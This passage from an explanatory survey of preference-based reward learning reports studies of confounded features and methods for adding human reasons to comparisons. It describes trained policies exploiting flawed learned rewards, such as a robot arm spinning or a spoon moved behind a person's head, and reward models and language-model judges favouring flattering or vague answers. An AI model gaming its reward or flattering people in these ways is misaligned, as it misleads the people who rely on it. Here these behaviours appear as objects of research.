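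A model trained on such data may learn either rule or a mixture. In a study of training with stated reasons, Hwang and colleagues measured this with a simulated arm that had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red for picking and pulling, and always blue for pushing and placing. They trained standard reward models without reasons, one for each task, and then swapped the colours. Some models received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, and others received images. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the recording with the larger cube.

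| Task | Numbers, same colours | Numbers, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

The pushing model that received numbers hardly used colour, so a confounded feature doesn't always mislead a model. The pulling model that received images relied almost completely on colour. Images probably increase this reliance because colour is easier to detect in pixels than size.

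More comparisons of the same kind helped only a little. Hwang and colleagues trained one model on both picking and placing, using numbers, and increased the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000. Its accuracy with swapped colours rose from 57.3% to 69.3% for picking and from 66.7% to 76.7% for placing.

### Accurate reward models and failed policies

An agent trained on a reward model learns whatever behavior scores highest, so the model's slight reliance on a wrong feature can have large effects. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. In their three main tasks, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target, feed a person with a spoon, or scratch an itch on a person's arm.

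Tien and colleagues made recordings of varying quality by having an expert policy act at random between 0% and 100% of the time. A program then compared every pair of recordings and marked the one with the higher true reward as preferred. Sets of 40, 120 and 324 recordings gave 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 1,770 comparisons between 60 new recordings, then used its scores to train a policy for a million steps.

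| Task | Comparisons | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success of the resulting policy | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 780 | 93.9% | 4.0% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 7,140 | 96.2% | 5.3% | 82.7% |
| Reaching | 52,326 | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 99.0% |
| Feeding | 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
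| Scratching | 780 | 86.9% | 0.0% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 7,140 | 91.8% | 0.3% | 97.0% |
| Scratching | 52,326 | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The policies failed even though they were trained enough to find behaviour that the reward model scored highly. In the reaching task with the most data, the failed policy scored 45.0 under the learned reward and −42.7 under the true reward, while the successful policy scored 3.4 and −5.6.

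In the reaching task, the true reward depends only on how far the arm's tip is from the target and how much force the joints apply. The reward model also received the joints' angles and speeds and the target's coordinates, which Tien and colleagues call distractor features. In the training recordings, faster rotation happened to go with slightly higher reward, and the robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Removing all the distractors greatly improved the policy, and its performance fell almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in.

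Removing distractors didn't help in the feeding task, where the model misused a feature that mattered. The true reward depends on the distance between the spoon and the mouth. In most recordings the spoon approached from the front, so the model could predict preferences from the signed difference between the two positions, which keeps changing in the same direction after the spoon passes the mouth. The learned reward was therefore higher when the robot moved the spoon behind the person's head than when it fed them. A teacher would not have corrected this error just by saying that the spoon's position relative to the mouth mattered.

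Scratching failed for another reason. The reward model had all the necessary measurements but didn't learn that a successful scratch combines contact, movement and limited force. More comparisons and larger models didn't solve the problem, but performance improved greatly when Tien and colleagues added a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch.

In the same study, noise also made confusion worse. When a simulated teacher chose according to the Bradley-Terry model and got about 3% of the comparisons wrong, the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons stayed high, but the policies performed much worse. Hiding a relevant feature can be just as damaging. In a version of the feeding task where the learned reward led to 97.3% success, hiding the food from the reward model reduced success to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food.

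HalfCheetah, a running task, was a partial exception. With 780 comparisons, the reward model scored the poor policy trained on it higher than the expert's. With 7,140 it scored them about equally, and with 52,326 it scored the expert's higher. The true reward in this task depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs. More data can therefore be enough when the relevant feature is simple and directly observed.

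### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they held out of its training data. These comparisons come from the same process as the training comparisons, so they usually contain the same correlations. In the box example, a model that relies on colour would get every held-out comparison right.

Accuracy also measures only whether a reward model ranks existing recordings correctly, but a policy can produce behaviour that appears in none of them. Suppose the model subtracts the distance to the target and adds 0.01 points per unit of rotation speed. If speeds in the recordings range from 0 to 10, rotation changes a score by at most 0.1 points and rarely affects a comparison. A robot that learns to spin at a speed of 1,000 gains 10 points, which may be far more than it could gain by reaching the target.

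This is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it is later applied to. The agent causes the shift by seeking high scores. Tien and colleagues measured the effect in the feeding task using EPIC, which calculates the distance between two reward functions. On the training behaviour, a reward learned from noisy choices was closer to the true reward than one learned from perfect choices (0.136 compared with 0.165). On the behaviour that appeared during policy training, the reward learned from noisy choices was further from the true reward (0.164 compared with 0.130).

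A better test would include comparisons in which the suspected features conflict. Hwang and colleagues found that reward accuracy under such changed conditions correlated strongly (0.92) with policy success in a second set of robot tasks. However, a developer can design a test with swapped colours only after suspecting that colour might be a problem.

### Length, formatting and agreement

Two chatbot answers usually differ in many ways at once, which makes confounding hard to avoid. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for features that predict people's choices in seven preference data sets, without choosing the features in advance. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one answer's list from the other's. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each input using a few features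 from a larger set, to break these differences down into 32 features per data set. About four features applied to any given pair. A language model described each feature in words.

A preference for a feature is measurable in a data set only if the two answers being compared sometimes differ in that feature. It is expressed if the difference also predicts which answer people choose. The table shows how much some features changed an answer's predicted chance of being chosen, with length held constant. LMArena collects votes from users of a public website, while annotators for Community Alignment and PRISM discussed values and contentious topics with chatbots.

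| Data set | Feature of the answer | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic, without criticism | +12 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 |
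| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |

Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations and may not reflect what caused people's choices. For example, Community Alignment annotators tended to reject answers that brought up sustainability. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because about 75% of the annotators described their politics as centre or left-leaning. Most of the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability, and annotators seem to have rejected those answers for being off topic. A reward model trained on their choices could still learn to penalise sustainability, even when a user asks about it.

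Some annotators wrote down why they chose an answer, so Movva and colleagues could compare these reasons with the discovered features. They used a language model to check whether each reason matched at least one feature active in the pair, and found a match in 60.4% of 5,000 cases, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. The features therefore often reflect what annotators thought they were responding to, but about 40% of the reasons matched no active feature. People's explanations can also be brief or mistaken.

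To find out whether people favour a feature for its own sake, researchers have to change that feature and keep the rest of the answer the same. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this by having a language model rewrite answers to be longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. The model then rewrote each result without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair had been rewritten. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority verdicts with those of four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference data.

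People appear to favour structured answers. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork comparisons, when only one answer had list-style formatting, it was the recorded choice 65.5% of the time. People liked structure even more in the rewritten pairs, where little else differed. The reward models agreed with the majority on about 85% of those pairs.

People seem to favour answers with jargon mainly because of something else that accompanies it. When only one answer in the Skywork sample contained jargon, that answer won 54.4% of the time, but people liked jargon less when it was the main difference. The reward models still scored answers with jargon higher, and their choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs. They differed at least as often on vague answers. Across all five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people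 and +0.36 for a reward model.

The results for length were weaker. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, though people's choices didn't support a general preference for length.

People and the reward models both chose flattering answers about half the time. Although these overall rates were similar, the models disagreed with the majority of people on about 40% of individual pairs. Three commercial language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

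However, the rewritten answers may exaggerate the features. One example replaces a plain sentence about blood pressure with one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". People might reject that sentence and still appreciate an occasional technical term. The judges were also different people from those whose choices are in Skywork, which may explain some of the difference.

### Can better data replace reasons?

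Ordinary comparisons would be enough to separate box size from colour, without explanations, if the two varied independently. The same is true of longer lists of features, provided that the designer can vary each one independently and the reward model can represent the right rule. Whether explanations are needed therefore depends on whether developers can obtain such data without already knowing which features to separate.

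Hwang and colleagues' results support part of this reply. They trained one reward model on all four cube tasks, with the larger cube red in two tasks and blue in the other two. With images and swapped colours, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 53.3% for picking, from 61.0% to 86.7% for pushing, from 46.0% to 83.3% for placing and from 5.3% to 58.7% for pulling. The improvement may be incomplete because the model also receives a description of the task, so it can learn to favour red cubes for picking and blue ones for pushing.

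Another option is to collect comparisons of whatever the agent learns to do, as Christiano and colleagues did for the backflip. A teacher who sees the arm spinning can then reject it. Tien and colleagues tried this for 50 rounds, adding ten recordings of the latest policy each time, but the policies still performed poorly. They describe the test as preliminary, so it shows only that new recordings don't guarantee a correction. They also tried penalising the agent for behaviour unlike the training recordings, but this made performance worse because the agent learned to exploit the penalty too.

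A learner could also track its own uncertainty. If it gave equal weight to the size and colour rules, it would be undecided between a large blue box and a small red one, and could ask about them. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) developed this idea in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, where "offline" means the recordings already exist. Their reward model keeps a probability distribution over its weights. It picks the recording whose place in a ranking would most reduce its uncertainty, then asks the teacher to compare that recording with ones already ranked to find its place. Sorting 32 recordings this way takes at most 129 answers and determines the order of all 496 pairs.

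The method was tested on six small grid worlds with built-in confounding. In one called Lava, the agent has to cross a row of lava to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples as the agent moves and calms when it stops, so in recordings where it walks straight to the goal and stops, calm water predicts success. An agent trained on these recordings may learn to seek calm water instead of the goal, which it can do by stopping anywhere.

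| Task | Standard comparisons | Chen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Empty grid | 12.90 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal usually in one place | 3.51 | 7.21 |
| Fetch a key, usually yellow | 10.60 | 11.52 |
| Go to a door, usually in the upper wall | 1.58 | 1.67 |

The figures are average true rewards over five runs. The new method did better mainly because it learned the wrong goal in fewer runs. Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. Every method did badly on the door task, and two other methods that also chose their questions were often no better than the standard one. The preferences in these tests contained little noise. A mistaken answer could do more harm in a ranking because it puts a recording in the wrong order relative to several others.

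No method of choosing questions can show which feature mattered if the features are perfectly correlated in all the available recordings. For example, if every large box is red and every small one is blue, the learner can only ask for new recordings. A learner whose prior strongly favours colour may also be too confident to ask, like the one that had learned the bench rule.

### Creating pairs that break the correlation

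Developers can write informative pairs instead of waiting for them to occur. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, added the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep scoring the other answer higher. On average, the models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in their scores on a general test. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

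However, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The reward models had favoured structure about as often as people did, and flattery less often. The new pairs always put the feature in the losing answer, so they trained the models to give lower scores to features that people often wanted. Counterfactual pairs work only if someone has correctly decided that the feature shouldn't count.

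He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model to suggest why a reward model preferred one answer to another. They checked its suggestions by adding the proposed feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. They identified six suspect habits this way, including padding, polished wording and repeating the user's details back to them. Another language model helped group and filter the candidates.

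He and colleagues then trained three reward models on pairs in which the rejected answer had one of these habits. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows scores on RewardHackBench, which tests whether a reward model resists superficial tricks, and on the benchmark's section about flattery and agreement.

| Reward model | Test | Original | More ordinary data | Targeted pairs |
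|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | Overall | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX | Agreement | 68.6 | 66.2 | 72.4 |
| RM-Mistral | Overall | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral | Agreement | 77.6 | 72.4 | 78.6 |
| Skywork V2 | Overall | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork V2 | Agreement | 79.5 | 76.2 | 77.1 |

Ordinary data achieved 60% to 71% of the overall improvement, which supports the view that more varied comparisons help. But it made all three models worse at resisting flattery and agreement, as one would expect if agreement and approval also go together in the new data. Targeted pairs did better on both measures, but they improved the strongest model by only about one point overall and left it worse at resisting agreement than before.

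Movva and colleagues changed the recorded choices instead of writing new answers. LMArena users often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal, so the researchers reversed up to 1,000 choices where this pattern was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on safety questions rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), and the model's other abilities did not measurably change. Users gave no reasons for their votes, and the votes alone were not enough to decide whether a dislike of refusals should count in those cases. The researchers had to examine the feature and decide that the dislike should not count.

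## Adding reasons to judgements

A teacher who picks a large red box over a small blue one can rule out colour as the reason by adding "because it's larger". Depending on the software, she might give her reason by marking the part of a recording that mattered, choosing a feature from a list, or explaining her choice in her own words. The learner can use the reason only if the training procedure turns it into a change in the model's parameters.

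### Marking the part that mattered

Karalus (2024), in *Tell me why*, has the teacher compare two recordings of a simulated robot and then mark the time steps that influenced her choice. A reward model already gives every step a score. To find out which steps affect its judgement most, the software calculates how much each score would change if the robot's position or movement were slightly different. It then compares these sensitivities with the teacher's marks and trains the model to minimise:

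loss = preference loss + 0.25 × annotation loss + 0.23 × structural loss

The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry one. The annotation loss grows when the model is insensitive to a marked step or sensitive to an unmarked one. The structural loss penalises all sensitivity, on the assumption that only a few steps matter.

Karalus tested this on three simulated robots, with 700 comparisons per run and ten runs for each robot. When the simulated teacher made no mistakes, average performance during training was higher with marks for all three, but the difference was clear only for Hopper, a one-legged robot. The robots eventually reached the same level with or without marks, so the benefit was faster learning.

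In these tests, a program rather than a person marked the steps, by calculating which ones mattered most to a policy that had already learned the task. People might choose differently, for example by marking the moment a robot falls instead of the bad step that caused it. Marks also show when something important happened but not what it was. If the teacher marks the moment when the arm lifts the large red box, the learner still can't tell whether she cares about its size or its colour.

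Highlighted words are more specific, because the feature that matters is often a word. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2021) trained three versions of ELECTRA, a pretrained language model, on 1,200 film reviews in which annotators had highlighted the words that showed whether the reviewer liked the film. The first version learned only from the labels, the second learned to predict both the label and the highlights, and the third predicted the label using only the words it expected a person to highlight. The table shows the percentage of reviews or posts that each version classified correctly.

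| Test data | Labels only | Label and highlights | Label from expected highlights only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other film reviews | 93.2 | 91.8 | 93.1 |
| Amazon product reviews | 72.8 | 75.5 | 84.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 79.0 | 84.6 | 94.7 |
| Tweets | 67.5 | 72.5 | 66.7 |

The highlights made little difference on other film reviews but often helped a lot on other kinds of text. A classifier trained on film reviews might learn that an admired director's name indicates a good review, which is no use for judging restaurant reviews. The word "horrible" means much the same in both. A developer who tested only on held-out film reviews would conclude that the highlights were not worth paying for. BERT, an older language model, was an exception, as it also gained about four points on film reviews.

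When ELECTRA learned to predict labels and highlights together, annotators' highlights on a quarter of the reviews raised its accuracy on Yelp to 84.5%, almost the same as with highlights on all of them.

Highlights did not help with natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On sentences from other sources, ELECTRA scored about 82 when trained to predict highlights as well as labels, and about 87 when trained on labels alone. Katakkar and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that almost any word in the inference data can support either answer, depending on the other sentence, so a highlight in one example is little help with the next. Annotators had highlighted about 80% of the different words in that data at least once, compared with about 21% in the film reviews.

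### Naming a feature

The most direct way to use a named feature is to let the user change its weight. Teso and colleagues describe EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words made it file a message as work or personal. Users can raise or lower the importance of any word because the classifier has a separate, readable weight for each one. Doing so helped them adapt the system to their needs more quickly.

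Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, add named features to preference comparisons. In their main example, a teacher compares mushrooms that differ in texture, colour, shape, height, weight and smell. She picks the better mushroom and also says which one is better on each feature. Training minimises a combination of two Bradley-Terry losses:

loss = (1 − β) × loss on whole mushrooms + β × loss on separate features

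Here β sets the balance between the two, and 0.5 worked best.

The teacher also says which features mattered to her choice. The software assumes the features she didn't mention were irrelevant. It then creates new comparisons by swapping the values of those features between the two mushrooms, keeping her choice the same. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and she names two, the software can swap the other four in 15 different combinations.

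In the box example, if the teacher says that size mattered, the software swaps the colours and records that she prefers a large blue box to a small red one. If a is the weight of size and b the weight of colour, the score difference is a + b in the original comparison and a − b in the new one. The total loss on the two comparisons is the same for b and −b, and it is lowest when b is 0. Training on both therefore removes the influence of colour without anyone having to record the robot lifting a large blue box.

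Bharadwaj and colleagues' rewritten chatbot answers break correlations in a similar way, but those researchers decided which features shouldn't count, whereas here the teacher decides. However, the software can exchange colours only because it has a table of features. Peng and colleagues point out that exchanging a property such as toxicity between two pieces of text would be hard.

The method also depends on why the teacher leaves a feature out. She may not mention a mushroom's weight because it matters slightly less than the colour, or because the two mushrooms weigh nearly the same. The new comparisons would then teach the learner that weight is irrelevant when it isn't. Peng and colleagues limit this risk by using only the values in the original pair, so they don't assume that a feature she ignored once never matters.

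In simulations with a perfect teacher, their method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons than the standard one. The advantage was largest when only one of the six features mattered. It also did better in a flight-booking task based on descriptions people wrote, such as a preference for American or Delta. GPT-4 converted these descriptions into lists of relevant features.

They then recruited 36 people online and gave each of them 30 pairs of mushrooms. Twelve just picked the better mushroom in each pair, twelve also compared every feature, and twelve compared the features and described which ones mattered. The reward models trained on the last group's answers were the most accurate, especially when few features mattered. That group didn't take significantly longer than the first, though the study could easily have missed a real difference with only 12 people per group.

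The researchers gave these participants a formula for how tasty each mushroom was and taught them to calculate it. The participants were not reporting their own tastes, and the reasons were already written down in front of them. The study shows that people can pass on a known reason with little extra effort, but it doesn't show that they know why they like things.

### Turning a sentence into a direction

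Teachers don't always have a list of features to choose from. Hwang and colleagues, who ran the cube experiments, designed a method called ReCouPLe that accepts a reason as an ordinary sentence. A language model that stays fixed during training converts the reason into a list of numbers, e, and the task description into another, t. A trainable network converts each recording into a third list, x. To score a recording, the method multiplies the corresponding numbers in x and t and adds up the results, which is written x·t.

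The method treats e as a direction in the space of these lists and divides the score into two parts:

reason part = (x·e)(e·t) / (e·e)

remainder = x·t − reason part

Suppose each list has two numbers, with e = (1, 0) and t = (0.8, 0.6). The teacher prefers a recording with x = (3, 2) to one with x = (1, 1). The preferred recording has a reason part of 2.4 and a remainder of 1.2, and the other has a reason part of 0.8 and a remainder of 0.6.

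Training combines three losses:

- **Reason loss.** This is the Bradley-Terry loss with only the reason parts as scores. The difference of 1.6 gives an 83% chance of the teacher's choice and a loss of 0.18.
- **Consistency loss.** This is the squared difference between the remainders, here 0.6² = 0.36. It falls to zero when the remainders are equal and the reason explains the whole preference.
- **Ratio penalty.** This applies when the reason part makes up more than a set share of the score, and stops the network from putting everything along the direction of the reason.

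A looser version replaces the consistency loss with one that only encourages the reason parts to differ by more than the remainders.

Hwang and colleagues tested the stricter version on the tasks where the robot should handle the larger of two cubes. The table shows how often reward models trained on images from all four tasks preferred the right recording after the colours were swapped. For the middle column, Hwang and colleagues adapted Peng's method by training the model to score the chosen recording higher on the stated reason, without restricting the rest.

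| Task | No reasons | Extra score for the reason | ReCouPLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | 53.3% | 80.7% | 96.0% |
| Push | 86.7% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Place | 83.3% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Pull | 58.7% | 83.3% | 98.0% |

The gains were smaller when the models received numbers instead of images. Accuracy rose from 70.7% to 77.3% for picking and from 84.0% to 88.0% for placing, but fell from 90.7% to 86.0% for pulling. With only two tasks, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.0% for picking and from 82.0% to 94.0% for placing.

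Most of the benefit came from the consistency loss. Without it, average accuracy in the two-task test fell from 87.2% to 72.6%, close to the 71.0% that the same kind of model achieved without reasons. The reason "because it's larger" apparently helped by implying that nothing else mattered. Peng's method relies on the same implication when it treats unmentioned features as irrelevant.

The sentence alone would not have been enough either, because these losses don't specify what "larger" looks like. If every large cube were red, the network could store redness along the direction of "the cube is larger" and still satisfy all three losses. In these experiments, the larger cube was red in some tasks and blue in others, while the reason was always the same, so size was the simplest feature that could explain the choices in every task. The reason therefore helped the model use variation already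 in the data, and it might not resolve the original box example, which has no such variation.

A second set of tests used several different reasons. In two pushing tasks, the background colour predicted which recording was better during training, and Hwang and colleagues then reversed the colours. Without reasons, accuracy on the two tasks was 36.7% and 22.7%. The strict version of ReCouPLe reached 71.3% and 76.0%, and the looser version 79.3% and 90.0%. The looser version probably did better because a preference often had several causes and the stated reason covered only one.

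All the reasons were synthetic. For the cubes, a program attached "the cube is larger" to every comparison. Replacing this with 16 different phrasings slightly improved the strict version's results. For the pushing tasks, the program calculated how much each part of the true reward contributed to the preference, then picked a reason at random, favoring parts that contributed more. No real teacher has such direct access to the causes of her own preferences, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be noisy or expensive.

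### Letting people edit the model's conclusions

A system can show people what it has concluded and let them correct it, instead of asking them for reasons. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tried this with about 900 people.

In their method, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into a few named dimensions. For films, the ten dimensions included emotional depth, humour intensity and visual spectacle. The language model then judges which of two films has more of each quality, and the software finds the matching directions in the 4,096 numbers that represent a film. The method can then describe a person's taste in films with ten weights instead of 4,096.

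After each choice, the person sees three statements about what the model would infer from it, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version of the interface, people could keep or remove each statement. In another, they could move it along a five-level scale from "prefer to skip" to "love". The software averages the answers for each dimension to get a target weight m, then looks for the weights w that minimise:

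loss on the choices + (λ/2) × sum of w² + (μ/2) × sum of (w − m)²

The second term pulls the weights towards zero and the third pulls them towards the edits. Together they act as a bell-curve prior centred on m × μ/(λ + μ). If λ and μ are equal, the prior is centred halfway between zero and the edits. Micallef and colleagues also used answers about features to change a prior, but only to rule out negative weights.

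Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two experiments after publishing their hypotheses and analysis plans. In one, 450 people judged which action was more ethical or understandable in everyday moral dilemmas. In the other, 449 people chose which film they would rather watch. Each person made 20 choices. About a third of participants saw no statements, and the rest used one of the two editing interfaces. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the model's accuracy at predicting each choice from the same person's other 19.

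| Change to the method | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random directions | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding edits, keep or remove | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding edits, five levels | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Five points is one more correct prediction out of 20, so the gains from editing are modest. The loss of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from no change. Edits helped most after the first few choices and helped less as more choices came in.

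Ten random directions are also an easy standard to beat. Principal components analysis, a common statistical method, finds the directions in which the options differ most, without any names or language-model judgements. It predicted choices between films about as well as the named dimensions did, but it was less accurate for dilemmas. Even when accuracy is equal, the named dimensions have the advantage that people can read and correct them.

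The accuracy gains come from settings that the researchers chose afterwards by cross-validation, which tunes on some participants and tests on others. The original live settings gave the edits too much weight and produced smaller gains. A system for a new kind of choice would therefore need a pilot study to set λ and μ.

In both experiments, people preferred the summaries of their taste that included their edits, even in the film version where edits didn't improve predictions. In that version, the average preference for the edited summary was 1.07 points on a six-point scale, more than twice as large as with the same interface for dilemmas, where accuracy had risen. People may like a description that agrees with what they have just told the system. A developer who judged that interface by user satisfaction would wrongly conclude that it worked better for films than for dilemmas.

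The edits also raise the problem of double counting, which Daee and colleagues tried to correct. The system derives each statement from the person's latest choice, so if she leaves the statement unchanged, that choice affects the weights twice, through the choice loss and through the prior. Her agreement adds information if she would have removed a false statement, but if people click through without reading, the model would only become more confident in its own guess.

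### Critiques and rubrics for language models

A written critique of a chatbot's answer can include points that nobody listed in advance. Many recent reward models write such a critique before choosing between two answers. Developers usually train these models by rewarding correct choices. A model that guesses will be right half the time, so this training also rewards bad critiques that happen to precede a correct choice.

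Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, reward a model both for choosing correctly and for writing critiques similar to those people wrote. Since human critiques are hard to collect in large numbers, a second model learns to predict the critique reward for comparisons that have no human critique. They report that the method consistently did better on several benchmarks than training on correct choices alone, which suggests that critiques contain useful information that choices lack. However, a model's critique may resemble a human one even if the model's choice doesn't depend on what the critique says.

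*EnGRICH* (2026) also combines a few human critiques with many comparisons that have none. It extracts the main points behind the critiques and uses them to supervise training on the other comparisons. Both projects treat human reasons as scarce, much as active learning treats labels.

Reward models can also learn to use reasons that no person wrote. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained a language model to write a rubric, a list of criteria, for each comparison. They counted a rubric as helpful if it moved a reward model's judgement towards the recorded choice and misleading if it moved it away. They then trained the reward model to assess rubrics critically. It scored up to 6.5 points higher on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, than models trained to reason from the same choices. Kawabata and Sugawara also found that poor rubrics made judgements worse.

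*C2* used no human reasons, which supports the view that better use of ordinary comparisons can replace some of them. But its test of whether a rubric is helpful can't separate confounded features. In the box example, a rubric that favours red boxes would move the model towards the recorded choices just as well as one that favours large boxes.

Reasons may help more when quality is a matter of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on 1,800 comparisons of creative and other subjective writing, after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. Standard reward models agreed with people 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing, while reward models that wrote out their reasoning agreed 81.8% of the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges agreed 53.9% of the time. These models can write reasons too, so the difference probably depends on how the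 models were trained. The study compared kinds of models and didn't test the effect of human reasons.

Critiques are themselves hard to judge. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), the critiques that people liked most did not always lead to better revisions. Training a model to write critiques people approve of may therefore improve how convincing they are more than how useful they are.

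### Can people say why they chose?

In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings without knowing that they were identical. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason.

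In a 2005 study of "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces they found more attractive, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. Many then explained why they had chosen the face they had been handed, and some cited details that the one they had actually chosen didn't have.

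An annotator who picks the longer of two chatbot answers might similarly say that it was more accurate. If this happens often, a method like ReCouPLe could do harm. It would fit her choices using features along the direction of "more accurate", and might encode length there. The model would then reward length as if it were accuracy, and a developer who read the reasons would see nothing wrong.

One reply is that developers don't always need to know what caused a choice. The shoppers would hardly want a website to recommend whatever appears on the right. Likewise, an annotator who is wrong about why she picked an answer may be right that she wants chatbots to be accurate. Her reason is then better evidence of what she wants than her choice is. This reply works for standards people would still endorse on reflection, but not for reasons they make up on the spot to fill in a form.

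Another reply is to treat a reason as uncertain evidence, as Daee and colleagues did with experts' answers about relevance. Suppose the learner considers size and colour equally likely to explain a teacher's choice of box, and people name the right reason 80% of the time. If the teacher names size, the odds in favour of size become 4 to 1, whereas more comparisons of large red and small blue boxes would leave them at 1 to 1. The learner can then test her reason by showing her a large blue box and a small red one. If she picks the large one, the odds rise to about 76 to 1.

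This calculation assumes that different people's errors are independent. If almost everyone blames the same wrong feature, as the shoppers did, collecting more reasons will make the learner confidently wrong. Comparisons that vary the suspected feature avoid this problem, so they are still needed as a check.

### Tastes that resist words, and the cost of asking

Some preferences may not have reasons of the kind these methods need. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers footballs to basketballs but has no opinion about the size, colour or bounciness of balls. A person may also like a melody without being able to say what she likes about it. If she is asked for a reason, the learner could end up relying on an explanation that is less reliable than her choice.

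Designers can make reasons optional to avoid this. ReCouPLe uses the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons without a reason, and its looser version allows other features to affect the score. Making reasons optional protects people who don't give one, but not those who feel obliged to.

Giving reasons also takes people time and effort, though how much depends heavily on the task. Teso and colleagues cite research in which people easily gave plenty of feedback when they could write freely. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Neural Model Performance through Natural Language Feedback on Their Explanations*, wanted people to correct graphs that a model had drawn to explain its reasoning. But checking several parts of each graph for repetition and consistency was so demanding that the researchers wrote a program to give the feedback instead. Karalus also acknowledges that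 marking steps takes more mental effort than choosing between recordings.

A fair test of adding reasons weighs them against the extra choices a teacher could make in the same time. Suppose a comparison with a reason takes five times as long as one without, which is within the range that Taneja and colleagues measured for their richer feedback. A set of 1,000 comparisons, of which 250 include a reason, then takes as long as 2,000 without reasons. Hwang and colleagues' two-task cube test covers both cases. The table shows accuracy after the colours were swapped.

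| Training data per task | Pick | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, no reasons | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| 1,000 comparisons, 250 with reasons | 78.3% | 94.0% |

Reasons were the better use of time here, even when they took five times as long to collect as labels. But the test had severe confounding and perfect reasons. On data like Katakkar and colleagues' held-out film reviews, where confounding did little harm, collecting more labels might have been better. The best use of a limited budget may be to ask for reasons only where several rules fit the choices equally well, which Hwang and colleagues suggest as future work.

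### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can supply reasons in seconds, which would remove most of the effort of collecting them. Whether these are the teacher's reasons depends on what the language model does. In Peng's flight-booking task, GPT-4 only converted people's descriptions into a list of features. It could make mistakes, but the list still depended on the description, so the information came from the teacher.

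A language model given only the choice can't supply the teacher's reason. Suppose two teachers both pick the large red box, one because she needs space for toys and the other because she likes red. A language model asked to explain their choices will give the same answer for both, probably "because it's larger", since it has no other information about either teacher. It adds only general knowledge of why people choose boxes, which is a prior over models and not a judgement by the teacher.

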